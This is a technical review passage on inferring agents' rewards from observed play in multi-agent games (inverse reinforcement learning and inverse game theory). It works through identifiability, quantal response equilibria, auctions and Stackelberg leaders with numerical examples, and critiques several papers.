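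Interchangeable agents may behave differently. The two drivers at the crossing have the same options and payoffs, yet in both pure equilibria one swerves and the other goes straight. An observer who pooled their recordings would conclude that each driver swerves half the time, which is not an equilibrium of the true payoffs. The model works again if the observation includes a feature that distinguishes the drivers, such as whether the other car is coming from the right. Both can then follow the same rule of giving way to traffic from the right.

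Limited observation also makes the rewards more ambiguous. Šošić and colleagues show that every reward that makes a policy optimal for agents who see the whole swarm also makes it optimal for agents who see only their surroundings, but not the other way round. The method also assumes that local rules can produce the observed behaviour. If a central controller with a view of the whole swarm directed the demonstrators, there may be no local policy that reproduces what they did.

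## Which rewards can be identified from equilibrium play?

Even an observer who knows every agent's policy exactly usually can't determine each agent's rewards. The Nash equilibrium conditions constrain an agent's payoffs only against the policies the other agents play. A quantal response equilibrium, in which agents sometimes choose worse actions, gives the observer equations instead of inequalities, but these determine only the agent's payoffs averaged over the other agents' actions. To recover an agent's payoff for every joint action, the observer needs assumptions about the form of the rewards, or observations of the same agent playing with others who behave differently.

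### The feasible set of one equilibrium

The feasible reward set of an observed Nash equilibrium contains every reward function under which no agent gains by deviating alone. This condition compares an agent's payoffs only while the other agents follow their observed policies, so it does not constrain the agent's payoffs against actions the others never take.

Freihaut and Ramponi illustrate this with the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, while one hunter can catch a hare alone. The second column of the table below gives typical payoffs for this game, with hunter 1's payoff first. It has two pure equilibria, one in which both hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare. If the recordings show both hunting stag, the feasible set imposes two inequalities:

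R₁(stag, stag) ≥ R₁(hare, stag)
R₂(stag, stag) ≥ R₂(stag, hare).

The other four payoffs can take any value. The last two columns show feasible games from the paper.

| Hunter 1, hunter 2 | Stag hunt | Feasible game A | Feasible game B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, stag | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stag, hare | 0, 2 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Hare, stag | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Hare, hare | 2, 2 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

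In game A, hunting stag is better whatever the other hunter does, so both hunting hare is no longer an equilibrium. Game B resembles Chicken. It has two new equilibria where one hunter goes for stag and the other for hare, and the worst outcome is for both to hunt hare. The recordings fit all three games equally well, although the original game is about coordination, game A involves no strategic problem, and game B is about avoiding a collision.

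### How a feasible reward can lead to bad play

Inferring the wrong game matters if someone uses the inferred rewards to compute new policies. Freihaut and Ramponi's Proposition 3.4 concerns this case. In the game in their proof, two players each choose a₁ or a₂ once, and their choices lead to a state where play stays forever. The table gives the true rewards and one set of inferred rewards. After the opening step, both players receive the same reward at every step.

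| Opening joint action | True opening rewards | True reward at each later step | Inferred opening rewards | Inferred reward at each later step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₁ | 3, 2 | 1 | 2, 2 | 1 |
| a₁, a₂ | 0, 0 | 0 | −1, 2 | 1 |
| a₂, a₁ | 0, 0 | 0 | 2, −1 | 1 |
| a₂, a₂ | 2, 3 | 1 | −2, −2 | −1 |

The demonstrators both choose a₁. This is also an equilibrium under the inferred rewards, because a player who switched alone would still get 2 at the start and 1 at each later step. But the inferred game has two more pure equilibria, in which the players choose different actions. If a reinforcement learning method returns one of these, both players get nothing at every step of the true game. Either player could gain 1 at each later step by switching alone, plus 2 at the start if they play (a₁, a₂) or 3 if they play (a₂, a₁). The Nash gap is therefore at least 2 + γ/(1 − γ), which is 11 at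 γ = 0.9 and 101 at γ = 0.99. This gap is of order 1/(1 − γ), the highest order possible when rewards are bounded. If the method picks one of the three equilibria at random, Freihaut and Ramponi show that the expected gap is at least 2/(3(1 − γ)).

The construction relies on ties, because neither mismatch could be an equilibrium if each player strictly preferred a₁ when the other played a₁. With a third action, the result no longer needs ties. Suppose matching actions still lead to 1 per step and mismatches to 0. The recordings don't constrain payoffs when neither player chooses a₁, so a feasible reward can make the mismatch (a₂, a₃) both players' favourite outcome.

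Freihaut and Ramponi state the proposition for every inference algorithm that returns a non-constant reward, but their proof only shows that the feasible set contains a bad reward. An algorithm could avoid the problem by giving each agent a reward of 1 for its observed action and 0 for any other. When the observed policies are deterministic, this reward is always feasible, and the observed play is its only equilibrium. But it avoids the problem merely by restating the demonstrations, and it doesn't explain why the agents acted as they did.

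The paper also tests how often the problem occurs in the constructed game. In each of 10,000 repetitions, the researchers picked a reward that was feasible for the observed equilibrium, computed the equilibria of the inferred game, chose one at random and measured its Nash gap under the true rewards. The inferred games had new equilibria from which a player could gain by deviating in the true game.

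### Recordings of several equilibria

As a remedy, Freihaut and Ramponi propose a smaller feasible set, which contains only rewards under which every equilibrium of the true game is still an equilibrium. (Their printed definition uses strict inequalities, which no mixed equilibrium can satisfy, so the discussion here uses weak ones.)

At the crossing this works well. The row driver's incentives depend on two payoff differences, the advantage of swerving when the column driver swerves and when the column driver goes straight:

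x = R₁(swerve, swerve) − R₁(straight, swerve)
y = R₁(swerve, straight) − R₁(straight, straight).

The true values of x and y are −1 and 9. The equilibrium in which the row driver swerves implies y ≥ 0, and the one in which the row driver goes straight implies x ≤ 0. In the mixed equilibrium, the column driver swerves with probability 0.9 and the row driver is indifferent, so 0.9x + 0.1y = 0. Together these conditions give y = −9x with x ≤ 0. Unless x and y are both zero, the observer has recovered the row driver's incentives up to scale.

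The remedy does not help when the true game has only one equilibrium. If two shops each earn more by charging a low price, whatever the other charges, the only equilibrium is for both to charge low prices. Observing it does not constrain either shop's payoffs when the other charges a high price, so a feasible reward can make high prices at both shops an equilibrium too. The remedy is also hard to apply, as Freihaut and Ramponi acknowledge, because the definition requires all equilibria, and computing even one in a general-sum Markov game is intractable in the worst case.

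Adding demonstrations has a similar effect with a single decision maker. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) studies several imperfect demonstrators who share one reward function. For each demonstrator, the observer specifies an upper limit ε on how far their return falls short of the best possible return, and keeps only the rewards consistent with that limit. The feasible set is the intersection of these sets, so adding demonstrators never enlarges it.

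Kim and colleagues also show that the set strictly shrinks if a new demonstrator's ε is below α/Z, where Z is the number of different state-action pairs the earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of (discounted) time the new one spends on other pairs. With Z = 20 and α = 0.1, for example, the condition is met when ε is below 0.005, on a scale where all rewards are non-negative and sum to 1. A constant reward is always in the set, so even when the set shrinks, the observer needs a further rule for choosing among the remaining rewards.

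### What noisy play reveals

Agents who sometimes choose worse actions give the observer more information. How often they make a mistake depends on how much payoff they lose by it, so the observer can use action probabilities to learn about the sizes of payoffs as well as their order.

Suppose agent 1 follows μ(a | s), agent 2 follows ν(b | s), and the two form a quantal response equilibrium. Write R^ν and T^ν for agent 1's opponent-averaged reward and induced transition probabilities. Agent 1 chooses action a with a probability proportional to exp(Q^ν(s, a)/λ), where

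Q^ν(s, a) = R^ν(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T^ν(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

R^ν(s, a) = λ log μ(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s′ T^ν(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

An observer who knows λ, the policies and the transition probabilities knows everything on the right except V, agent 1's long-run value (including its entropy bonus). Any function V gives a reward that explains the behaviour, which is the shaping ambiguity again. In a one-step game V is a single constant, and it cancels when the observer compares two actions:

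λ log [μ(a) / μ(a′)] = R^ν(a) − R^ν(a′).

The log-odds of agent 1's actions therefore reveal only differences in its opponent-averaged reward. The payoffs for individual joint actions affect the log-odds only through this average, which is weighted by agent 2's action probabilities.

Freihaut and Ramponi use this to describe the whole feasible set. The observer may choose agent 1's payoffs freely against all but one of agent 2's actions, and the equation then determines the payoffs against the remaining action b. This last step divides by ν(b | s), so it multiplies any error in the average by 500 if agent 2 chooses b once in 500 encounters.

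There are far fewer equations than unknowns. In a one-step game where the two agents have |A| and |B| actions, agent 1's reward has |A| × |B| entries, but its action odds provide only |A| − 1 equations. Part of this shortfall doesn't matter for agent 1's behaviour, because adding the same amount to all its payoffs against a given action b doesn't change its choices. That leaves (|A| − 1) × |B| payoff differences, of which (|A| − 1) × (|B| − 1) remain undetermined. With five actions each, there are 25 payoffs and 4 equations, and 16 of the 20 differences that affect behaviour remain undetermined. With several opponents, |B| counts their joint actions, so the shortfall grows exponentially with the number of agents.

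At the crossing, the row driver has two payoff differences and one equation. When λ = 3, each driver swerves with probability 0.68, and the equation is

0.68x + 0.32y = 2.2.

The table lists three of its infinitely many solutions, calculated directly from the equation before rounding.

| Advantage of swerving if the other driver swerves (x) | Advantage of swerving if the other driver goes straight (y) | The game, if both drivers have these payoffs |
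|---|---|---|
| −1 | 9 | Chicken |
| 2.2 | 2.2 | Swerving is always better |
| 9 | −12 | Each driver wants to do what the other does |

In the last game, a crash is a Nash equilibrium. At λ = 3, the game has three quantal response equilibria, whereas Chicken has only one. In one, the drivers swerve with the recorded probability of 0.68, and in another with probability 0.92. In the third, they swerve with probability 0.02 and crash in 96% of encounters. This behaviour has a Nash gap of 8.6 in Chicken. The difficulty behind Proposition 3.4 therefore remains when agents are noisy. An inferred game may have several equilibria even if the true game has only one.

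Freihaut and Ramponi repeated the test on the constructed game, but with demonstrators who played a quantal response equilibrium. No new pure equilibria appeared, and the inferred rewards correlated more strongly with the true ones than when the demonstrators played a Nash equilibrium. The crossing shows that noisy observations don't guarantee these results. They may depend on limits on the size of the rewards, or on how the algorithm chose among feasible rewards.

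### When is the noisy equilibrium unique?

Freihaut and Ramponi expect regularised games to have a unique equilibrium. They do not prove this, but cite Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021) on learning in multi-agent competition. The claim does not hold for all general-sum games, since the crossing has three quantal response equilibria at λ = 1. That count, and the conditions below for two-action and general one-step games, were calculated directly from the softmax equations and do not come from the paper.

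For two agents with two actions each, a simple condition guarantees uniqueness. Let Δ₁ be the change in agent 1's advantage for one of its actions when agent 2 switches actions, and define Δ₂ in the same way. For the row driver, the advantage of swerving changes from 9 to −1 when the column driver starts to swerve, so Δ₁ = −10, and by symmetry Δ₂ = −10. A softmax probability changes at most a quarter as fast as its log-odds. If agent 2 changes the probability of an action by a small amount, agent 1's response therefore changes by at most |Δ₁|/(4λ) times that amount, and agent 2's response to that response by a further factor of at most |Δ₂|/(4λ). When the product of the two factors is below 1, following the responses once around always shrinks the difference between two policies. Two different equilibria would have to stay the same distance apart, so there can be only one. The condition is

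λ > √(|Δ₁ Δ₂|) / 4,

which is λ > 2.5 at the crossing. It is sufficient but not necessary, since the two additional equilibria disappear at about λ = 2.04.

Some games have a unique equilibrium for every positive λ. With two actions each, this happens whenever Δ₁ and Δ₂ have opposite signs, because one agent's response then rises with the other's probability while the other's response falls. It also happens if either is zero. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* that two-player zero-sum games with more actions also have a unique quantal response equilibrium. In other two-player one-step games, a similar argument guarantees uniqueness if λ exceeds the largest absolute payoff. This condition is cruder and would require λ > 10 at the crossing.

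Having several equilibria can help the observer. At λ = 1, recordings of the symmetric equilibrium give 0.78x + 0.22y = 1.2. Recordings of another equilibrium, in which the row driver nearly always swerves and the column driver swerves with probability 0.27, give 0.27x + 0.73y = 6.3. The only solution to both equations is the true values, x = −1 and y = 9, so an observer who had recordings of both equilibria and could tell them apart would recover both payoff differences, including their scale.

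### Recovering the opponent-averaged reward

If the observer only tries to recover the opponent-averaged reward, the problem becomes single-agent IRL in the induced MDP, so single-agent results apply. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied an agent whose policy maximises its return plus an entropy bonus. They proved that for any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any function V of the state, exactly one reward function makes the policy optimal with V as its value function. Since V can be any function, a single policy in a single environment never identifies the reward.

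A second environment with the same reward can remove this freedom. Suppose the transition probabilities or the discount factor differ, and the agent responds optimally in both environments. The observer then has two expressions for the same reward:

λ log μ₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁ Σ_s′ T₁(s′ | s, a) V₁(s′) = λ log μ₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂ Σ_s′ T₂(s′ | s, a) V₂(s′).

This gives |S| × |A| linear equations for the 2|S| unknown values of V₁ and V₂, where |S| is the number of states. The equations cannot determine all of these values, because adding a constant to the reward shifts both value functions without changing behaviour. If 2|S| − 1 of the equations are linearly independent, the constant is the only remaining ambiguity. Rolland, Viano and colleagues derived this rank condition in 2022.

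Freihaut and Ramponi apply the same condition to the induced MDP. Their version needs no change in the physical environment, because a new policy for agent 2 changes the transitions agent 1 experiences. They see this as an advantage of the multi-agent setting, since finding a different opponent may be easier than building a different environment.

However, the theorem requires agent 1's opponent-averaged reward to stay the same when agent 2's policy changes. This condition holds if agent 2 affects only the transitions, for example when another driver's position blocks the road but their actions don't directly affect agent 1's reward. This condition fails at the crossing, because the average advantage of swerving, 9 − 10q, depends on the column driver's probability q of swerving.

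### Rewards that add across agents' actions

An assumption about the form of the reward can separate an agent's payoff from its opponent's policy. Freihaut and Ramponi consider rewards of the form

R₁(s, a, b) = R_A(s, a) + R_B(s, b),

in which each agent's action makes its own separate contribution. For example, two factories on a lake may each pay to filter their waste and suffer from whatever the other releases. The cost of a filter doesn't depend on what the other factory does.

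In a one-step game, R_B adds the same amount to all of agent 1's actions, so it cancels from the log-odds:

λ log [μ(a) / μ(a′)] = R_A(a) − R_A(a′).

The observer now has |A| − 1 equations for |A| − 1 differences and can recover all of them. These differences hold whatever agent 2 does. R_B remains unknown because it never affects what agent 1 chooses. The observer could learn from the factory's behaviour what a filter costs it, but not how much the other factory's waste harms it.

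When the game has several steps, the observer also has to determine the value functions. If agent 1 faces the same opponent policy in two environments, the average of R_B is the same in both and cancels, which leaves the single-agent rank condition of 2|S| − 1. Freihaut and Ramponi conclude that R_A is then identifiable. More exactly, the observer recovers the sum of R_A(s, a) and the average of R_B in state s, up to one constant, which is enough to compare agent 1's actions within a state.

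They also give a condition under which the observer is supposed to recover R_B as well, using two environments with different opponent policies. The appendix requires a matrix with |S|(|B| + 1) columns to have rank |S|(|B| + 1) − 1. (The main text prints a required rank larger than the number of columns.) No data can satisfy the appendix's condition. In a state where the two opponents behave differently, for any two constants, there is an addition to agent 1's reward that depends only on agent 2's action and averages to one constant against the first opponent and the other against the second. If the opponents differ in every state, making such an addition in each state, using the same two constants, leaves agent 1's behavior against both opponents unchanged, since a fixed bonus at every step affects no choice. Two constants therefore remain free, while the condition allows for only one. If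 the opponents act alike in some state, R_B is already underdetermined there.

Additive rewards also exclude much of the strategic interaction in games. In a one-step game, they make each agent's best action independent of what the others do. An observer who assumed additive rewards at the crossing would have to set x = y, and would infer that swerving is always better by 2.2. This would fit the recorded behaviour perfectly, so the observer could not detect the mistake from the data. The assumption is less restrictive in games with many steps, because agents can still affect one another through the state.

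### Zero-sum games with linear payoffs

If the agents' rewards are related, every agent's behaviour provides information about the same unknowns. Liao and colleagues use this in two-player zero-sum games. They also assume that the payoff is a weighted sum of d known features,

R(a, b) = φ(a, b) · θ,

where φ(a, b) lists the features of a joint action and θ contains the weights. The row player receives R and the column player receives −R. They write the noise parameter as η = 1/λ and assume that the observer knows it.

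Suppose the row player has m actions and the column player has n. Comparing each action with a baseline, action 1, gives

Σ_b ν(b) [φ(a, b) − φ(1, b)] · θ = λ log [μ(a) / μ(1)]
Σ_a μ(a) [φ(a, b) − φ(a, 1)] · θ = −λ log [ν(b) / ν(1)].

The first line supplies m − 1 equations and the second n − 1, all linear in θ. Liao and colleagues prove that θ is unique if and only if their coefficient matrix has rank d, which requires at most m + n − 2 features. If each player has five actions, the observer can recover up to 8 weights, but not 25 unrelated payoffs.

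The rank also depends on how the agents play, so having enough equations does not guarantee it. In matching pennies, let the only feature be +1 if the coins match and −1 if they differ, so that θ is the stake. Both players show heads half the time whatever the stake is. The coefficient of θ is zero in both equations, so the observer can't determine θ. Suppose instead that matching on heads pays three times as much as matching on tails. The players then no longer choose evenly, so at least one coefficient is nonzero and the recorded frequencies determine the stake.

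When the rank condition holds, the method has two steps:

1. Estimate both players' action probabilities, for example from the frequencies in the recordings.
2. Substitute the estimates into the equations and find θ by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors.

When the rank condition fails, infinitely many weights θ satisfy the equations. The method then returns the set of all θ that nearly satisfy them and do not exceed a chosen size. Liao and colleagues prove that this set converges to the true feasible set as the number of recordings grows, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of that number.

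They tested both cases in simulated matrix games with λ = 2, using between 1,000 and a million recorded joint actions and repeating each test 100 times. In one game, the players had four and six actions and the payoff had two features, so 8 equations determined 2 weights. The estimated weights and payoffs converged to the true ones at about the predicted rate. The other game had six actions per player and six features, and its weights were not fully identifiable because too few of its 10 equations were independent. The estimated payoffs did not converge to the true ones, but the equilibrium computed from them converged to the observed one, so checking only the predicted behaviour would not have revealed the difference between the two cases.

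Liao and colleagues extend the method to zero-sum Markov games with a fixed number of steps. The unknown weights now describe the long-run value Q of each joint action, and at each step the equations from all states share the same weights. The observer obtains the reward by subtracting the discounted expected value of the next state from Q. An error at a later step carries over to the reward at the step before it, so they require the rank condition to hold at the current step and every later one.

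The paper's assumptions rule out a full rank of d in this setting. Liao and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities are also linear in the features. Since these probabilities sum to 1, some weighted sum of the features equals 1 for every state and joint action. Adding a multiple of that sum to Q shifts Q by a constant, which changes no player's choices, so the rank is at most d − 1. If this is the only missing direction, the reward is still identifiable up to a constant at each step. If other weighted sums of the features depend only on the state, the shaping ambiguity also returns.

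The Markov game experiment used four states, five actions per player, six steps and two features. The table gives the average errors over 100 repetitions. The equilibrium error is the total variation distance between each player's true policy and the policy that the inferred rewards imply, summed over the two players.

| Sample size | Error in the rewards | Error in the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
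| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

Liao and colleagues conclude that their reward estimates are statistically consistent, meaning they approach the truth as data accumulate. The equilibrium errors support this for behaviour, since ten times as much data reduced them by a factor of 2.9, close to the 3.2 expected from a square-root rate. The reward error fell only by a factor of 1.7, and by just 8% when the sample doubled from 50,000 to 100,000. Part of the reward error may never disappear, as one would expect if the data do not fully determine the reward.

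## Do the inferred rewards predict behaviour towards new opponents?

A reward can explain every recording of an agent and still give wrong predictions when the agent faces a new opponent. At the crossing, under the reward that Fu and colleagues inferred from a single equilibrium, the row driver swerves whatever the column driver does. The real row driver goes straight when the column driver goes straight less than 10% of the time. The recordings don't show this difference because the column driver always went straight in them.

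The loss from the mistake depends on the driver. A row driver who always swerves loses at most 1, when the opponent always swerves too. The inferred column driver always goes straight and loses 9 if the opponent does the same.

### Player-agnostic rationality

Fu and colleagues propose a criterion for rewards that remain valid when the opponents change. An inferred reward R̂ᵢ is ε-player-agnostic if, for every agent i and every policy π₋ᵢ of the others,

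| max over πᵢ of R̂ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − max over πᵢ of Rᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) | < ε,

where Rᵢ is the true reward and both expressions are expected returns. Strong rationality, their earlier criterion, compares learned policies with the demonstrators' policies and does not restrict what an agent would do against someone else.

The printed definition compares the best returns rather than the policies that achieve them, so it doesn't quite capture the idea. Swapping the row driver's payoffs for swerving and going straight reverses every prediction, even though the best return against every opponent stays the same. Adding 5 to all payoffs changes no predictions but violates the condition for small ε. A more direct test is to compute the agent's best response to a new opponent under the inferred reward and measure how much the agent loses under the true reward by playing it, as in the losses of 1 and 9 above. The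 auction experiment in the same paper comes close to this by measuring what a bidder earns with an inferred reward.

### The auction experiments

In a first-price auction, everyone submits one bid, and the highest bidder wins the item and pays what they bid. Each bidder knows only their own valuation, which is what the item is worth to them. Fu and colleagues simulated four bidders whose valuations came from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 1.0, 1.33, 1.66 and 2.0. They trained the bidders against one another until their strategies settled, then inferred each bidder's reward from the bids.

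The observer doesn't see the valuations behind individual bids. Fu and colleagues assume that a bidder with a higher valuation always bids more, so the observer can infer from each bid the random draw that produced it. Using these inferred draws worked about as well as using the true ones. When the mean valuation was the only unknown in the reward, the estimates approached the true means in first-price auctions, second-price auctions (where the winner pays the second-highest bid), and a multi-item version of the second-price auction that search engines use to sell advertising slots.

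For the transfer test, Fu and colleagues lowered the mean valuations of bidder 1's three rivals by 1, to 0.33, 0.66 and 1.0, and let the rivals adapt. The table gives bidder 1's average payoff, with standard deviations over repeated runs.

| Bidder 1's strategy | Original rivals | Weaker rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy under the true reward | 0.257 ± 0.005 | 0.464 ± 0.006 |
| Strategy copied from the original auction | 0.208 ± 0.055 | 0.386 ± 0.117 |
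| Strategy from an inferred neural-network reward | 0.223 ± 0.026 | 0.366 ± 0.050 |
| Strategy from an inferred mean valuation | 0.252 ± 0.010 | 0.458 ± 0.003 |

The inferred valuation earned 98% of the true reward's payoff against the original rivals and 99% against the weaker ones. The neural-network reward's share fell from 87% to 79%. Fu and colleagues attribute the drop to identifiability, because the network can fit the original auction with a reward that is wrong elsewhere.

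The copied strategy's share was 81% before the change of rivals and 83% after it, so the table doesn't support the paper's claim that the change made copying less effective. The paper describes this strategy as the equilibrium strategy of the original auction, which should have earned the full 0.257 there, so the 81% suggests that the copy was imperfect.

The simulated auction also differs from a real one. To make payoffs vary smoothly with the bids, Fu and colleagues let each bidder win with a probability proportional to the exponential of their bid. A bidder who offers 1.0 against three bids of 0.5 wins only 35% of the time. The winner pays the highest bid, even if someone else made it.

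### Why the one-parameter reward carries over

Fu and colleagues inferred the bidder's valuation with their single-agent reduction, which keeps the rivals' behaviour fixed as recorded. The inferred valuation still predicted the bidder's behaviour well against other rivals, because the auction rules already specify how a bidder's payoff depends on everyone's bids. The observer only has to estimate what the item is worth to the bidder, which doesn't depend on who else takes part.

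The calculation is simple in an ordinary first-price auction. Let G(b) be the probability that a bid of b beats all rivals. A bidder with valuation v chooses b to maximise (v − b)G(b), and setting the derivative to zero gives

v = b + G(b) / G′(b).

Suppose the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Then G(b) = b and v = 2b, so a bid of 0.30 reveals a valuation of 0.60. If the rivals weaken and their highest bid now lies between 0 and 0.20, the best bid for this valuation is 0.20, which always wins. An observer who knows the valuation can predict the change. A copied strategy would keep bidding 0.30 and pay 0.10 too much. So would a strategy computed from a reward of 1 for bidding 0.30 and 0 for any other bid, which fits the original recordings just as well. (Fu and colleagues say that a bidder facing weaker rivals should bid more, but in an ordinary first-price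 auction the best bid usually falls, as it does here.)

Even when the reward has only one unknown, the data may not determine it. When the crash payoff was the only unknown at the crossing, an observer could infer it from the behaviour of noisy drivers. But if the drivers play a pure Nash equilibrium in which the row driver always swerves, an observer can infer from the recordings only that a crash is no better than −1 for the row driver.

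The restriction also has to be true. A bidder who enjoys beating a particular rival will bid more when that rival is present. An observer who assumes a single valuation would count this enjoyment as part of it and predict bids that are too high once the rival has left.

### What a second opponent adds

Fu and colleagues mention that, instead of restricting the reward, one can record the same agent, with the same reward, against different opponents. To see how this works in the crossing, let x again be the row driver's advantage from swerving if the column driver swerves, and y the advantage if the column driver goes straight. With λ = 1, the log-odds of swerving equal the average advantage.

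Against a column driver who goes straight 10% of the time, the row driver swerves in half of all encounters. Against one who goes straight 30% of the time, the row driver swerves in 88%. These rates give two equations:

0.9x + 0.1y = log(0.50/0.50) = 0
0.7x + 0.3y = log(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2.

The equation for the 10% opponent implies y = −9x. Substituting this into the other equation gives x = −1 and y = 9, the true values. The observer can now predict the row driver's behaviour towards any opponent. For instance, if the column driver goes straight half the time, the average advantage of swerving is 4, and the row driver should swerve in 98% of encounters. Recordings of the row driver facing this opponent would test the model, since a different swerving rate would mean that the driver's payoffs or noise level had changed, or that the softmax was wrong.

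The calculation requires only that the row driver responds to each column driver's actual policy, so the observer must record the row driver's behaviour after any period of adjustment. The two column drivers don't have to be in equilibrium with the row driver.

The opponents must also differ enough that measurement error doesn't hide the change in the row driver's behaviour. If the two column drivers went straight 10% and 11% of the time, the row driver would swerve in 50% and 52.5% of encounters respectively. An observer who measured the second rate as 50%, an error of 2.5 percentage points, would conclude that x = y = 0 and miss the payoffs entirely.

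In a larger one-step game where the opponent has |B| actions, an observer needs |B| opponents whose policies are linearly independent, meaning that no policy is a weighted sum of the others. The recordings then determine all the payoff differences that affect the agent's choices. The number of policies needed grows exponentially with the number of other agents, but known features reduce it, as the single valuation did in the auction.

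### If the noise level is unknown

The equations above use λ = 1. If the observer doesn't know λ, the right-hand sides become 0 and 2λ, and the solution is x = −λ and y = 9λ. The observer still learns that the advantage of avoiding a crash is nine times as large as the advantage of going straight past a driver who swerves. Predictions for new opponents depend only on x/λ and y/λ, so they also stay the same provided λ doesn't change. For the same reason, recordings with more opponents wouldn't reveal λ.

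The observer can no longer compare payoffs with anything outside the game. Suppose a city introduces a fine of 1 for going straight. The row driver's swerving rate against a column driver who goes straight 10% of the time would rise from 50% to 73% if λ = 1, but only to 62% if λ = 2 and the payoffs are twice as large. The observer could therefore determine the scale of the payoffs by recording the response to a fine of known size. Without such a reference point, the observer also can't tell whether one driver has more at stake than another or just makes less noisy choices.

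*Blind Inverse Game Theory* handles the problem in zero-sum games whose payoffs are weighted sums of known features. Its method estimates the ratio of the weights to λ by least squares, then separates the two by assuming the length of the weight vector. If the assumed length is wrong by some factor, the estimated weights and λ are wrong by the same factor, but the relative sizes of the weights are unaffected. In a simulated game with 20 actions per player and eight features, the error in the relative sizes stayed low for assumed lengths from a tenth to ten times the true value.

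### Leaders and followers

An observer who can take part in the game can act as an informative opponent instead of waiting for one. Bergerault and colleagues study this case in Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. The follower knows the leader's action probabilities but not the action drawn from them. For example, the leader could be a ranger service that sets patrol frequencies, and the follower a poacher who has learned them. The leader knows its own reward and wants to infer the follower's.

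Let J(μ) be the leader's expected reward when it commits to μ and the follower responds. The Stackelberg sub-optimality of μ is

SubOpt(μ) = max over μ′ of J(μ′) − J(μ).

Unlike the Nash gap, Stackelberg sub-optimality accounts for how the follower reacts when the leader changes policy. Suppose the row driver is the leader and has inferred the column driver's reward from recordings in which the row driver swerved and the column driver went straight. Under the inferred reward, the column driver always goes straight, so the row driver's best option is to swerve and get −1. But if the row driver committed to going straight, a perfectly rational column driver would swerve, and the row driver would get +1. The recorded play has a Nash gap of zero and a Stackelberg sub-optimality of 2.

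Bergerault and colleagues use this measure to define strategic identifiability, which requires that a leader who plans with the follower's inferred reward does nearly as well as one who knows the true reward. The data don't have to determine the true reward. In the example, the row driver only needs to learn that the column driver would swerve to avoid a crash, not the exact crash payoff.

The paper assumes that the follower's reward is a weighted sum φ(a, b) · ω of d known features, where a is the leader's action and b is the follower's. It also assumes that the weight vector ω has length at most S, and that the follower chooses b by a softmax with a known λ (η in the paper is 1/λ).

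Noise in the follower's choices helps the leader. A perfectly rational driver always swerves if the opponent goes straight more than 10% of the time and never swerves if the opponent does so less often. A leader would have to search for this threshold and would then know only that y = −9x. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) calls this benefit of noise a blessing of bounded rationality. It cites a result that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed to learn the best leader strategy from exact best responses grows exponentially with the size of the game.

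### When one leader policy is not enough

Lemma 2 in Bergerault and colleagues shows that even infinitely many recordings of a follower responding to a single leader policy can be insufficient. The proof constructs two games that look the same under that policy. In both, the leader chooses a₁ or a₂, the follower chooses b₁ or b₂, and the leader gets 1 if the follower chooses b₁ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the leader chose each action half the time in the recordings, and let q be the probability of a₁ in a new policy.

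| | Follower's average advantage from choosing b₁ | Leader's best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | q − 0.5 | Always a₁ |
| Game 2 | 0.5 − q | Always a₂ |

At q = 0.5 the advantage is zero in both games, so the follower chooses b₁ half the time and we can't tell the games apart from the recordings. But the leader's best policy in one game is the opposite of its best policy in the other. With λ = 1, if the leader always chooses a₁, the follower chooses b₁ with probability 0.62 in Game 1 and 0.38 in Game 2. In either game, a leader that always chooses the wrong action gets 0.24 less than it would under the best policy, and one that keeps mixing evenly gets 0.12 less.

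The proof repeats this for every recorded policy by shifting the point at which the follower is indifferent. It shows that no algorithm can guarantee, with a probability above one half in both games, that the leader loses no more than

c = (1/3) [1/(1 + e^(−1/λ)) − 1/2],

which is 0.077 for λ = 1. The difficulty also arises at the crossing. Against an opponent who goes straight 10% of the time, a driver with x = 1 and y = −9 swerves as often as the real driver, but would respond in the opposite way to any change in the opponent's policy.

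The lemma concerns specially constructed games. In other games a single leader policy is enough, for example when the follower's choices between its |B| actions supply d independent equations for the d weights. This requires |B| − 1 to be at least d.

### Choosing informative policies

A leader who can vary its policy still needs time to learn. Theorem 1 considers a game in which the leader has d actions and wants the follower to choose b₂. Only one of the leader's actions makes b₂ more attractive, and only slightly. The leader has to find it, and K rounds allow about K/d trials of each action. For d ≥ 32 and K ≥ 4d (and a bound S that is not too small), Bergerault and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there is a choice of the special action for which the expected sub-optimality is at least

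(R_max / 44) √(d/K),

where R_max is the largest absolute value of the leader's reward. The constant is small, and with d = 32 and K = 3,200 the bound is only about 0.2% of R_max. The rate matters more, because it means that halving the loss in the hardest cases takes four times as many rounds.

The paper's algorithm comes close to this rate. After a warm-up with policies computed in advance, it repeats these steps:

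1. Find the weights ω̂ that make the follower's recorded actions most probable.
2. For every possible leader policy, estimate how much the follower's response would reveal about the weights.
3. Commit to the policy that would add most to what the earlier rounds have revealed.
4. Record the follower's action.

The measure in step 2 is the Fisher information, which for a softmax follower is

I_μ(ω̂) = (1/λ²) Cov[ψ_μ(b)].

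Here ψ_μ(b) is the feature vector of the follower's action b, averaged over the leader's policy μ, and the covariance is over the actions the follower would choose. Step 3 chooses the μ that maximises the trace of G⁻¹I_μ(ω̂), where G is the sum of the Fisher information from all earlier rounds. This favours policies under which the follower's choice is hard to predict and depends on weights that are still uncertain.

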